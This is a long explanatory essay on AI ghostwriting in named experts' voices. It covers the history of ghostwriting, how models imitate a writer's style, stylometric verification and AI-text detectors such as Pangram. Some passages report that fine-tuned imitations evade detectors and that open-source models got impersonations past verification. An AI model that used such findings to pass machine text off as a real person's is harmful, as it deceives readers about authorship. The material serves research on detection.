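# AI ghostwriting in a real expert's voice, and what it does to public expert writing

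## What does an expert's name on a text tell the reader?

AI ghostwriting is the practice of having a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, draft a text that then appears under a person's name as their own work. Politicians, executives and celebrities have long used human ghostwriters. Language models offer a similar service to anyone with a browser, including the doctors, economists, engineers and academics who write for the public. The practice became a newspaper controversy in August 2026, when the *Wall Street Journal* defended an op-ed (a signed opinion piece by someone outside the paper's staff) that the investor Stanley Druckenmiller had used AI for (Semafor, *The AI writing taboo begins to fade following WSJ op-ed*, 2026).

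This section is about named experts, meaning real, identifiable professionals whose name or voice a text uses. "Voice" means the habits of wording, rhythm, argument and stance by which readers recognise a writer.

An expert's name does most of its work where readers cannot check the argument themselves. Suppose a cardiologist writes in a newspaper that a new guideline would put too many people on statins. Few readers will look up the trials. They lean on the byline, and they infer roughly four things from it:

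1. She holds this view. Ask her over dinner and she would say the same.
2. She reached it by her own reasoning. She read the trials or treated the patients, and weighed the matter herself.
3. She is competent to judge it. She can tell a good argument about statins from a bad one.
4. She will answer for it. If the column is wrong, she will correct it, defend it or lose some of her reputation.

One of these inferences can easily be right when another is wrong. A paid advocate can reason well towards a conclusion she does not hold, and a minister can answer for a policy he barely understands. The second inference is the easiest to overlook because it seems to follow from the first, but it matters separately. If five cardiologists separately review the evidence and all conclude that the guideline goes too far, a reader has something like five pieces of evidence. If the five sign a text that somebody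 else wrote, the reader has one argument and five endorsements, whose value depends on how carefully the cardiologists read the text.

### Ghostwriting before language models

Knapp and Hulbert (2017), in *Ghostwriting and the Ethics of Authenticity*, define ghostwriting as writing material for another person who takes the credit, where both agree that the audience will not see the writer's role. That agreement separates it from plagiarism. The practice goes back at least to Athens in the fifth century BC, where Lysias wrote courtroom speeches for litigants. Anderson's *Ghost Writing* traces the word to a Nebraska newspaper of 1908.

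Ghostwritten speeches support more of the four inferences than one might expect. *The ethics of speechwriting in the contemporary practice of the profession* (Świątczak-Wasilewska, 2024) surveyed twenty speechwriters, most of whom worked for governments. One who wrote for a Swedish prime minister described "hours and hours of dialogue", after which the writer knew what the prime minister wanted to say and how. A speaker who works this way holds the view, has done a good part of the reasoning aloud, and answers for the result in public. Other speechwriters are less involved in the speaker's thinking. In 1969 the Nixon White House set up a separate writing department, and the people who wrote the president's speeches no longer took part in debating the policy.

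Even a ghostwritten speech has a check built into it, since the speaker has to say it aloud. Knapp and Hulbert tell how Warren Harding, campaigning for president in 1920, disagreed with his own text halfway through and told the crowd, "I didn't write this speech and I don't believe what I just said." They also describe the head of a $50 billion company who read out a speech on ethics in her industry that she had never seen. Her audience then questioned her in a lively discussion, which gave them a test of her competence that readers of a printed column don't get.

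Ghostwriting a book for an executive takes more time and money. Fortune (2015) put the median fee at around $50,000 and the time for interviews, writing and rewriting at a couple of months to several years. The interviews usually tie the book to the client's own views and experience. But the client may not read the finished book, as Fortune noted of some "authors", or take the blame for its faults. Stuff's *If using ChatGPT is cheating, what about ghostwriting* (2026) recalls that the physician David Agus blamed his ghostwriter for the plagiarism in his popular science books.

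Bylines became least reliable on op-eds. Kennedy's *AI commentaries are an abomination* describes the usual routine, in which a staff member or consultant talks to the official or executive, writes the piece and gets final approval. Some public relations firms skipped the conversation. Adler's *Will Shill for Nukes* (2004) reports the best-documented case involving academic experts. In March 2004 the *Austin American-Statesman* ran a column on nuclear waste under the name of Sheldon Landsberger, a professor of nuclear engineering at the University of Texas. A Washington firm working for the nuclear industry's lobby had produced it. Landsberger told Adler that he agreed with the piece, had read it a couple of times and had spent "all of 15, 20 minutes" on it. He had been receiving such columns two or three times a year for four or five years.

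Adler then searched newspaper archives and found the same sentences under other names. Between 1990 and 1996, the director of nuclear medicine at a Nebraska hospital, a professor in Pennsylvania and an associate dean in Texas each promised that a proposed local waste dump would be "among the safest and best-engineered waste facilities" in the country. A professor in North Carolina used a close variant, so a reader following the issue across states would have counted four experts making the claim.

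The firm's founding partner, Bill Perkins, defended the practice on the ground that nobody would submit an article they did not fully agree with. Jonathan Knight, an ethics specialist at the American Association of University Professors, replied that a reader who sees a name on an article assumes that the person developed the ideas in it. Both can be right, because Perkins was defending the first inference and Knight the second. Landsberger did hold the view. He was competent to judge it, and he answered for it too, with a letter of apology in the *Statesman*. Only the reasoning was somebody else's, and that was enough to mislead readers about how many experts had thought the question through. (Landsberger's own complaint was that other professors had been getting the same columns.)

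The same arrangement has appeared outside nuclear power. Retraction Watch's *Unearthed emails* (2017) reports that Forbes took down all of Henry Miller's columns after emails showed that the agricultural company Monsanto had ghostwritten one of them. His contract had required his "own original writing". Companies have also ghostwritten articles in scientific journals, as in the case covered by Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025).

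### The argument over deception

Communication scholars have argued about ghostwriting since at least 1961, when Ernest Bormann called ghostwritten speeches a deception akin to plagiarism. Bormann, whom Knapp and Hulbert quote at length, reasoned that an audience gets to know a candidate through the candidate's words. If one collaborator supplies the humour, another the worldliness and a third the intellect, the audience is judging a person who does not exist.

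The standard defence of ghostwriting rests on three assumptions that Matthew Seeger set out in 1992: executives are too busy to write, hiring a writer is like hiring an accountant, and audiences know that speakers have help. The last matters most, because listeners who already assume there is a speechwriter draw no false inference, so nobody has deceived them. That assumption is plausible for a president, but much less so for a professor of engineering, whom few readers would expect to have a ghostwriter. The accountant comparison also seems weak for experts. Nobody treats a tax return as evidence of what the taxpayer knows about tax, but an expert's column is worth reading largely as evidence of what the expert thinks.

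People in the trade mostly defend ghostwriting. Gallicano, Brett and Hopp (2013), in *Is ghost blogging like speechwriting*, surveyed 291 members of the Public Relations Society of America about blogs that staff write under an executive's name without disclosing it. Gallicano told Platform Magazine that about 71 percent found the practice permissible, provided that the ideas come from the executive and the executive approves the text. Most of Świątczak-Wasilewska's speechwriters rejected Bormann's charge outright, and one called it "stupid".

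These people are defending their own work, and Gallicano and colleagues found that those who ghosted blogs were much more likely to approve of the practice, so the percentages are weak evidence of whether readers feel misled. The conditions they set are more informative. Even the defenders want the ideas to start with the client and the client to read the result, and some of the speechwriters objected to too little collaboration and to speeches that lobbyists had written. Landsberger's column met the second of the defenders' conditions but not the first.

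Deborah Brandt, who studies literacy, looked at ghostwriting from the writer's side. In *The status of writing*, Brandt (2015) argues that writing has increasingly become a product that people buy and sell. A ghostwriter's client buys, among other things, the standing that comes with having written something. Her earlier article on ghostwriting took its title from a question Congressman Dennis Kucinich asked, which Long River Review quotes as "If a president has a ghostwriter…who's the president?"

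*Brandt and Ghostwriting* (2012), a reader's summary of that article, picks out two observations that apply directly to experts. Ghostwriters often do the research, so the knowledge in the text may start out as theirs, and some admitted to making clients seem smarter. That undercuts the third inference. Readers also take writing as a sign that somebody spent time on the matter and therefore cared about it.

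Brandt also found, in her interviews with people who write at work, that they worry about whether the text is true and fair, even though they are mostly anonymous and not technically responsible for it. They "sweat it", as she told the National Endowment for the Humanities in *The Rise of Writing*. A text with a human ghostwriter therefore often had a second person, besides the named author, who cared about getting it right.

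### What a model changes

Most working experts used to write their own material because a ghostwriter cost too much, at $50,000 a book or even a few hundred dollars a column. When an expert got a ghostwriter for free, as Landsberger did, somebody else was paying and usually had an interest in the outcome. Readers could therefore trust an ordinary academic's byline without thinking much about it. A model costs little or nothing per column, so readers lose that reason for trust.

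When AI produces a draft in under a minute, reading it properly becomes the slowest step and the obvious one to skimp on, whereas a person who waits a week for a draft will probably read it. The speed also lets experts publish on subjects they would never have spent a weekend writing about.

A human ghostwriter needs material, so the expert has to sit down and say what they think, often to somebody who asks awkward questions. With an AI model, this interview is optional. The expert can still dictate for an hour or ask the model to push back, but they can also get 800 fluent words from a one-line instruction.

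A human ghostwriter can also consult people other than the named expert. Bruss (2011), in *Ghosting Authenticity*, interviewed Alan Perlman, who wrote speeches for executives at General Motors and Kraft. Perlman had no training in economics, so when he wrote for the company's chief economist, friends on the economics staff gave him lessons. His general rule was to have somebody he could call to confirm that a technical passage was right. A model with a search tool can check a published statistic, quite possibly faster and better than a junior press officer. But it has no information about what happened on the ward last week, or why the department dropped last year's estimate, unless somebody types it in.

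A single AI model now ghostwrites for millions of people. The nuclear lobby's ghostwriter wrote for only a few professors, and a reporter could catch him by finding his repeated sentences in a newspaper database. A model can word the same argument differently each time, which makes the common source harder to spot.

### From correcting commas to writing the column

"Used AI" can mean very different things, and a court faced a similar problem in the late nineteenth century. Stuff describes the case, in which a sculptor went to court over the claim that an assistant, or "ghost", had made his works. The judge held that an artist could honestly accept some mechanical help, but that beyond a certain point accepting it became dishonest. He then had the sculptor model a bust on the spot.

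For text, three terms help. Drafting means producing the text. Editing means changing text the person wrote, and condensing means shortening it. In between lie several steps:

| What the model does | What the expert supplies | What the reader can still infer |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects spelling and grammar | Every claim, reason and sentence | All four |
| Condenses | A full text, longer than needed | All four, if the expert checks which caveats went |
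| Edits substantively: reorders, rewrites, proposes points | A full draft | The reasoning is the expert's except where the model added to it |
| Drafts from notes or dictation | The claims and the reasons for them | The reasoning, as far as the notes go |
| Drafts from a topic or a one-line conclusion | A name and perhaps approval | Agreement, competence and answerability at best, and only if the expert reads closely |

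The share of words that a model wrote is a poor measure of how far the byline misleads readers. Knapp and Hulbert point out that human editors sometimes rewrite extensively without being called ghostwriters, because the original text and its argument came from the author. An expert who dictates a complete argument and has a model write it up has used AI ghostwriting in the full sense, but readers still get most of what the byline led them to expect. They may be misled more when an expert writes 700 words and accepts one new paragraph from the model that contains the decisive argument. Condensing can also mislead, because cutting 1,200 words to 700 means choosing which qualifications to keep. Deleting "some" from "statins help some patients under 50", for example, broadens the claim.

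It also matters who asks for the text. The request may come from the expert, who knows what they think and can check the draft against it, or from someone the expert has authorised, such as a press officer or a chief of staff. Grimm (2022), who considers ghostwriting inherently deceitful, opens *Ghostwriting as a Critical Lens* with a scenario of the second kind. A finance chief gives the marketing manager the basic message for a blog post, the manager hires a freelancer, and the finance chief leaves for a school performance while the post goes up under his name. He authorised the post, but how well he knows its reasoning depends on how much of it he passed along and whether he saw the draft.

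The request may also come from a stranger, such as an admirer, a satirist, a lobbyist or someone who needs text for a website. Even if the stranger's text happens to match the expert's opinions exactly, the reader would be wrong to think that the expert had reasoned it through or would answer for it, unless the expert later reads and adopts it, as Landsberger did.

A column can move between these categories over time. Authorship drift is a gradual shift, across pieces published under one name, from text the person wrote to text a model wrote. In an invented example, a hydrologist named Ruth Amsel writes a column about floods and water policy for a regional newspaper every two weeks. In January she writes each column herself and has a model fix the commas. By May her drafts are too long, so she has the model cut them from 1,100 words to 800 and checks the cuts. During the autumn field season,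 she dictates her argument, the model turns it into prose, and she rewrites about half. The next spring she gives the model two lines and her ten latest columns, so that it will sound like her, and changes only a few words of what it writes. By that December, her department's press officer chooses the topic and pastes in the ten latest columns, all of which the model drafted. Amsel approves the result between meetings.

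Amsel never decided to stop writing the column. Her name and photograph still appear on it, and readers who learned to trust them in the first year still do. She remains a competent hydrologist and would probably answer for a mistake. But whether she holds the view in a given column now depends on how closely she read it, and the reasoning stopped being hers sometime in the second year, though even she might struggle to say when.

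## How does a model copy a particular expert's voice, and how well?

The hydrologist in the example above pasted ten old columns into a chatbot so that the result would sound like her. That is one of four common ways to make a model imitate a particular writer. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability, picking one and repeating. With no other guidance, a chatbot's probabilities produce the smooth, tidy prose that its developer trained it to write. All four methods shift those probabilities towards the words that the writer would have chosen.

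### Four ways to obtain a voice

The cheapest way is to name the person. A request for a column "in the style of" a well-known economist works as far as the training data linked that name to a way of writing. It tends to bring out what the person is famous for, such as pet subjects and catchphrases. Most experts aren't famous for their prose at all, so the name adds little beyond the general manner of their profession. (By July 2026 ChatGPT was also refusing such requests for famous authors, as Moon reported in *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles* (2026).)

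Fame doesn't guarantee a good copy either. WashU's *ChatGPT struggles to imitate famous authors* describes a project, begun in 2024, in which Gabi Kirilloff and Claudia Carroll had a GPT model write in the style of ten nineteenth-century authors. Their team built a classifier that used 207 features, such as sentence length and word frequency, to tell the imitations from the originals. The best version was right 99 percent of the time. Imitations of Mark Twain passed as authentic far more often than the others. Kirilloff and Carroll theorize that much of the online text linked to Austen or Dickens comes from fans, reviewers and adapters, while most of the text linked to Twain is by Twain. If they are right, a model asked to write like a much-discussed economist may draw more on what others have written about the economist than on the economist's own writing.

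Pasting in sample texts avoids that problem. The samples change the text the model predicts from but leave its parameters, the numbers set during training, unchanged. The model can pick up habits that are visible in the samples, such as paragraph length or a liking for opening anecdotes. Habits that consist only of doing something more or less often than other writers are harder to copy. An expert who writes "however" half as often as her colleagues might use it three times in ten columns, but those columns don't show that a colleague would have used it six times. Current models do accept a lot of sample text. *Experiments With Fable's Fiction* describes giving Anthropic's model Fable all of the author's short stories and asking for a new one.

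A stored style profile turns samples of an expert's writing into instructions for a model. Techdirt (2026) describes an elaborate profile used by Mike Masnick, who runs the site. He fed Techdirt articles to three models, asked each for a style guide and had another AI tool merge the results. He gives his working model the merged guide, ten of his favourite articles, relevant links and a list of things to avoid. One rule is to leave his swearing alone, because the model kept suggesting milder words. A chatbot's memory feature does something similar with less effort, by keeping notes from earlier conversations and using them in later ones.

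A profile of an expert's voice includes only what a person or model managed to put into words. A description such as "dry, sceptical, fond of parentheses" may be accurate and still fit thousands of people. It can also lead to caricature, because a model told to use parentheses may put them in every paragraph.

Fine-tuning goes further and changes the model's parameters by continuing its training on one person's work. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, did this for 30 living authors. They bought each author's complete works as e-books and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o then wrote a description of what happens in each passage, and they trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to produce the original passages from the descriptions. Whenever the model makes a word such as "however" too likely,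 training lowers its probability, so the model learns how often the author uses particular words, even if nobody has ever noticed those rates.

Training a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author. Training alone cost $25 per million tokens (words or pieces of words), so training on a columnist's collected 50,000 words would cost a few dollars.

In an early experiment in 2023, a group of bioethicists built AUTOGEN by fine-tuning GPT-3 on their own published papers to draft academic prose in their style. GPT-3 is long obsolete and AUTOGEN is now mostly of historical interest, but it was trained on the work of real experts, while most later experiments used writing by novelists, product reviewers or office workers.

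Both pasting and fine-tuning rely on samples that the person wrote. By the end of the hydrologist's second year, her latest columns are themselves AI imitations of her writing, so a model that learns from them imitates those imitations.

### Measuring likeness

One way to judge an imitation is a blind preference test, in which readers see two passages without knowing who or what wrote them and pick the one closer to the author's style. This is the right test if the concern is that readers will mistake the imitation for the expert's own writing. But the result depends heavily on which passage the imitation is compared with, and readers notice some of an author's writing habits and miss others.

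Authorship verification comes from forensic linguistics and looks for writing habits that people miss. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and then emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she used a lot of semicolons and copied them, but forensic linguists could tell that he was using them for a different grammatical purpose.

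A verification program compares a disputed text with texts that a person certainly wrote and scores how strongly the evidence favours a single author. Several current programs are neural networks trained to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts by the same person end up close together. If the disputed text falls within a set distance of the known ones, the program counts it as a match.

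Burrows's Delta, which John Burrows introduced in 2002, is simple enough to work out by hand. It uses the commonest words in the language, such as "the", "of" and "but". Writers need these words whatever the topic, and *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (2026) points out that writers find it difficult to regulate them consistently. The calculation has four steps:

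1. List the most frequent words in a reference collection of texts.
2. For each writer, work out what share of all their words each listed word makes up.
3. Turn each share into a z-score by subtracting the collection's average and dividing by its standard deviation. This stops "the" from swamping the rarer words.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two writers' z-scores for each word, and average the differences.

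For two texts $A$ and $C$ and $M$ words, that gives:

$$\Delta(A,C)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left|z_i(A)-z_i(C)\right|$$

Researchers have since proposed many variants, and *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics* (2026) lists several. The classic use is to settle disputed authorship. For example, *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) measures the distance from the novel to each candidate author and names the nearest.

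Here is an invented example with three words. Suppose "but" makes up 0.6 percent of an expert's words, while the average in the collection is 0.5 percent with a standard deviation of 0.2. Her z-score for "but" is then (0.6 − 0.5) / 0.2, or 0.5. The other scores work the same way:

| Word | Expert | Model's default style | Model's imitation of the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| but | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
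| the | −1.0 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| and | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

The imitation differs from the expert by 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6, an average of 0.53. It differs from the model's default by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, an average of 0.23. The expert and the default are 0.77 apart on average. The imitation is closer to the expert than the default is on every word, but it has covered only about three-tenths of the distance. A reader who compared it with the model's usual prose might well call it a good likeness, even though it is still closer to the model than to the expert as measured by Delta.

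A real analysis uses far more words. A distance of 0.53 also means little until one knows how far the expert's own columns lie from each other. (Applied to successive columns, the same arithmetic can track a change of style over time.)

### Imitation from samples

Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested how well six models imitate ordinary people's writing in *Catch Me If You Can?*. They took emails, news articles, blog posts and Reddit posts by 400 writers and had a model summarise each text. Each tested model then wrote a new version using the summary and five other pieces by the same person, and a verification program compared the result with the original. The tested models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick.

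The program matched 95 to 97 percent of the imitations to the right person for news and emails, 50 to 66 percent for Reddit, and only 17 to 21 percent for blogs. On news, it was most likely matching subject matter, because journalists tend to cover the same topics repeatedly. Wang and colleagues also ran some of the models with only the summary and no writing samples, and those models still scored 93 or 94 percent on news. They could hardly have learned a journalist's style from a summary that another model wrote. The blog result is a better guide to voice. Giving the models five samples roughly doubled the match rate for blogs, from about 9 to about 19 percent.

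Wang and colleagues also found that giving the model ten writing samples instead of two changed very little. Picking samples on the same topic as the new text, which is probably what most people would do, made the imitation worse. For emails, a second program, used to identify the writer, included the right person in its top five guesses 69 percent of the time with random samples and 36 percent with samples on the same topic. Wang and colleagues think that a narrow selection gives the model too little of the writer's range.

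Zeng and Nini tried a harder test. They had GPT-4o rewrite emails, text messages and tweets to pass as a particular person's, then checked the results with six verification methods from the forensic literature. The methods mostly rejected the imitations, and elaborate prompts did no better than a one-sentence request. Several methods rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than they rejected texts by other people.

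Zeng and Nini traced this at least partly to vocabulary. People reuse favourite words and stock constructions, and GPT-4o's imitations were consistently more varied than the real writing of the people it imitated. Zeng and Nini also suspect that two of the neural methods were partly detecting machine writing in general. If so, a rejection by those methods doesn't prove that GPT-4o failed to imitate the particular person.

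Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek 3.2, and OpenAI's GPT 5.2 and GPT 5.2 Pro. They chose 100 Amazon reviewers with unusually consistent styles, which should have made the task easier. Each model was given three of a reviewer's reviews and wrote a new one on a different kind of product. Gupta and Ishihara then measured the distance between the new review and the samples, using one of the neural methods that Zeng and Nini had used.

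On that scale, two reviews by the same person are about 0.20 apart and two by different people about 0.37, and anything under 0.26 counts as a match. Gemini 3 Pro's imitations averaged 0.30, and 32.5 percent of them matched. The match rate was 2.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.5 percent for Grok, and zero for the other three models. GPT 5.2 averaged 0.45, so its imitations were, on average, further from the reviewer's own writing than another person's reviews would be.

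Gemini's lead came mostly from copying. Gupta and Ishihara searched its output for sentences that appeared word for word in the samples, such as "And THAT is all that matters to me". They found around 700 under each of their two prompts, with slightly fewer under the one that strongly forbade copying. When they compared each reviewer's own texts with one another, they found 58 repeated sentences.

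An expert's column could have the same fault. A draft can sound just like her because it repeats sentences from her earlier columns, and regular readers would eventually notice. Gupta and Ishihara also found that the consistency of the samples was the best predictor of success, so a columnist who writes to a formula is probably easier to copy.

All three experiments used simple methods that an ordinary user might try, but more strategic attempts can do better. Gupta and Ishihara cite Alperin and colleagues (2025), who used open-source models to get impersonations past verification systems in up to 78 percent of cases.

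### What fine-tuning changes

To test their fine-tuned models, Chakrabarty and colleagues first had 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes imitate 50 award-winning authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same brief, which contained 20 sample excerpts, a description of the style and a detailed account of what the passage should contain. The fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o then imitated the 30 living authors. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared the passages blind, and nobody judged their own work.

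The odds ratios below sum up their choices. A figure above 1 favours the model and a figure below 1 favours the human imitator.

| Question | Readers | Model with samples in the prompt | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is closer to the author's style? | Trained writers | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| | General readers | 1.06 | 16.65 |
| Which is better written? | Trained writers | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| | General readers | 1.82 | 5.42 |

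Odds ratios make the gaps look bigger than they are. The 8.16 means trained writers picked the fine-tuned model's passage as closer in style about 74 percent of the time, and the 16.65 means general readers did so about 80 percent of the time. Still, the reversal among trained writers is striking. Fine-tuning also removed most of the traces that AI detectors (classifiers that estimate whether a model wrote a text) rely on. The detector Pangram flagged 97 percent of the prompted passages and only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues checked that the fine-tuned models weren't reciting the books the way Gemini did.

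Readers found the model's imitation closer to Atwood than a talented graduate student's, but they never had to tell it apart from Atwood's own writing. Each fine-tuned model contributed just one passage, so the right-hand column rests on 30 machine-written passages, all literary. An 800-word argument about statins makes different demands from a short literary passage, and nobody has run the same experiment on expert commentary.

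Even fine-tuning failed to capture some voices. In the University of Michigan School of Information's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), Dhillon singles out Tony Tulathimutte, whose fiction mixes transgressive humour with internet slang and sudden changes of tone. The model's version was fluent but not much like him. He may have written too few books to train on, as Dhillon suggests, but across all 30 authors the amount of text had almost no relation to how good the imitation was. Dhillon's other explanation, that this kind of writing is hard to reproduce without making it generic or sanitised, seems more convincing, and Masnick's trouble with swearing is consistent with it.

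### Why readers and software disagree

Readers often accept imitations that verification programs reject. Much of this conflict arises because the two tests measure different things. The readers in Chakrabarty's experiment chose the better of two imitations, while a verification program checks whether the author could have written a text, so an imitation can win the readers' comparison and still fail verification.

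Readers also judge style by different things. Trained writers agreed moderately well about which prompted passage was closer to an author's style. General readers agreed barely more than chance (a kappa of 0.10, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement), although they were shown a real passage by the author. Most people seem unable to get a firm sense of a writer's style from a short extract, and they probably go by subject, mood and a few conspicuous habits, which are the easiest things to copy. Most newspaper readers are general readers. Those who have followed a columnist for ten years may do better, but no one in these experiments knew an author that well.

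The methods of imitation differed too. All three verification experiments relied on samples in the prompt, and prompted imitations did badly both in those experiments and with the trained writers. The evidence for fine-tuning from readers and AI detectors is strong, but Chakrabarty and colleagues did not run an authorship verification program on the output.

*Generation, Evaluation, and Explanation of Novelists' Styles with Single-Token Prompts* (2025) comes closest. It fine-tuned GPT-3-based models on nineteenth-century novelists, and a classifier usually assigned the output to the intended novelist, with 82 percent agreement where the classifier was most confident. But the features that identified the novelists included the names of Dickens's and Twain's characters and Melville's references to ships and the sea, so the result is weak evidence that the models copied the novelists' prose.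 A fine-tuned model could quite possibly pass a proper verification test, but for now that is a guess.

### Do the newest models do better?

Gupta and Ishihara's models were current in January 2026, and the evidence about later ones is mostly informal. In *fable is good*, the novelist Sloan was astonished that Fable could adopt his eccentric way of organising code, but he wrote that "Fable can't match my writing style". In a 2026 post, a writer called artifex0 examined how close models like Fable come to copying the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Gwern lists the post in *'AI mode collapse' directory* with the answer "Not Very".

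Alexander should be easy to imitate, because he has a large body of work online and many admirers who quote it. But writers judging imitations of themselves, and fans judging imitations of a favourite writer, know that a machine wrote the text. In *Can AI Replace Me Already?*, Hanania argues that such judgments aren't worth much without blind testing, so he surveyed his own readers. He has a point, since the trained writers in Chakrabarty's experiment would presumably have said beforehand that they could spot the machine's writing.

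On present evidence, newer models given writing samples in a prompt don't clearly imitate individuals better than GPT-4o did, even though they are far more capable at almost everything else. A likely reason is that developers train chatbots hard to write in a consistent, agreeable style, and progress in mathematics or programming doesn't change that. No one has repeated the fine-tuning experiment on a 2026 model, which could produce even better results.

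### Style without the judgement

In most of these experiments, the researchers supplied the content. Wang and colleagues gave the model a summary of what the person had written, Chakrabarty and colleagues gave it a detailed outline, and Zeng and Nini gave it a finished text to rewrite. They were measuring how well a model can imitate a person's style when someone else has decided what to say. Gupta and Ishihara left more of the content to the model by having it review a new kind of product, but they measured only the style and didn't ask the reviewers whether they would have liked the product.

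Deciding what to say is most of an expert's job. Suppose a town has to choose between raising its levee and buying out the houses behind it, and a hydrologist is due to write a newspaper column about the choice. A model fine-tuned on her past columns would reproduce her short sentences and dry asides. If she has favoured buyouts before, the model would probably favour one here, and its position would often match hers. But she might look at the soil survey and decide that this levee is worth raising. The model couldn't learn that from her old columns, and readers have most to gain from asking her when she departs from her usual view.

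A current model could also read the soil survey and reason about it, perhaps very well. The column would then contain the model's judgement in her voice, and readers would credit that judgement to her.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports interviews with trained writers who had preferred the text of fine-tuned models. Many of them began to value writing for the process and intention behind it instead of the quality of the prose. A novelist who does this can seem to be changing the standard after losing, but readers of an expert's column have always wanted something close to that process and intention from the byline.

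## What signs show that a model now writes under an expert's name?

After Stanley Druckenmiller's op-ed appeared in the *Wall Street Journal*, the reporter Jeff Stein phoned him about one line in it. If 30-year bonds had to yield 5.5 percent to find buyers, Druckenmiller had written, "that isn't a crisis. It is an invoice." Stein asked whether a chatbot had produced this, and Druckenmiller said that he writes everything with AI now, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense*. (AI drafted Abu-Fadel's article too, as a note at the bottom explains.)

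Few experts are so relaxed about it. When the author denies using AI, or nobody asks, the evidence has to come from the text, the author's other writing, or records of how the text was written.

### Wording

Models overuse certain words. Scientific American's *Each AI Chatbot Has Its Own Distinctive Writing Style* lists "delve", "underscore", "noteworthy" and "commendable" among those ChatGPT overuses. Such lists go out of date quickly and don't carry over well between models. In a collection of short texts about diabetes, ChatGPT tended to write "blood glucose levels" and Gemini "high blood sugar".

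Sentence patterns and habits of argument are probably more durable signs. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked current models to identify the source of stories, news articles and op-eds and explain their answers. According to the models' explanations, GPT's op-eds use many aphorisms and balanced contrasts, much like the line about the invoice. Claude's contain a concession followed by a rebuttal and end on a polished line, and Gemini's use stock idioms and dramatic adjectives. Hedged assertions suggested that a model had written the prose, while precise technical detail suggested that a person had decided what to say.

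Any one of these signs is weak evidence, because columnists wrote aphorisms and conceded points long before 2022. Several of them in every paragraph are stronger evidence, and people who know AI prose well do notice. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, cite research showing that experts on AI can recognise its writing, but point out that there is far too much text for them to read. Newspapers have often relied on their editors' instinct instead. Brandon McGinley, who used to edit the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette*'s opinion section, told Nieman Lab that his two-person team relied on "gut". Editors seldom find out whether they were right about a submission, so their instinct has little chance to improve.

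### How AI detectors work

Some detectors measure perplexity, which is how hard a text's words are for a language model to predict. Models tend to produce likely words, so low perplexity suggests machine writing. But famous human texts can also have low perplexity if they were in the model's training data. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) gives the Declaration of Independence as an example.

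Emi and Spero founded Pangram in 2023, and it has become the detector that journalists reach for. Substack now lets readers scan posts with it, as Columbia Journalism Review's *Pangram dreams of a slop-free future* reports. Pangram is a neural network that learns from examples, and its makers trained the 2024 version roughly as follows:

1. They collected about 28 million human-written documents from 2021 or earlier.
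2. For some of these, they had language models write a "mirror", a new text that closely matched the original's content.
3. They trained a first classifier to tell originals from mirrors. Because each pair covers the same ground, the topic gives no clue.
4. They ran the classifier on more of the human documents, picked out those it wrongly flagged, added them to the training set with new mirrors, and trained again.

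The last step protects human writers the most. Most pairs are so easy to tell apart that the network soon stops learning from them, but the wrongly flagged documents give it harder examples. Later versions also train on human texts that a model has partly edited, as Ronacher (2026) explains in *Interpreting Pangram*.

Pangram 4, an AI text detector, came out in 2026. The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* reports that, by the company's own figures, it wrongly flags 0.0041 percent of human-written texts, or about one in 24,000, and misses 0.34 percent of AI text.

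### Independent tests

Jabarian and Imas, two economists at the University of Chicago, tested four detectors in 2025 on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on matching passages by four models. In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested three detectors on 495 pre-2022 passages by 99 established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Visokay, Pan and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on a random sample of old web pages. Desai and colleagues tested Pangram 4.1 on documents from 24 public datasets, but they aren't fully independent because Emi is one of them.

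| Test of Pangram | Human texts | Wrongly flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 | 0 to 0.75%, depending on genre | 0 to 2%, depending on genre and model |
| Epoch AI | 495 | 0 | 0 of 297 with a plain prompt, 30 of 297 imitating an author |
| Visokay and colleagues | 20,100 | 2 (0.01%) | 29% of a non-English benchmark |
| Desai and colleagues | 9,687 | 0 | About 3% of fully AI-generated texts |

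Jabarian and Imas tuned each detector's threshold on the same passages they tested it on, which makes all of the detectors look more accurate than they would on new passages. The Epoch test is too small to rule out a false positive rate of half a percent, but the larger samples suggest a rate of about 0.01 percent or lower.

The assumption is fair for some other detectors. In the Chicago test, an open-source detector trained on GPT-2 output wrongly flagged 78 percent of human news articles, while GPTZero flagged 1 percent and Originality.ai 0.3 percent. In Epoch's test, Originality.ai flagged 19 of the 495 human passages, and 16 of those were fiction.

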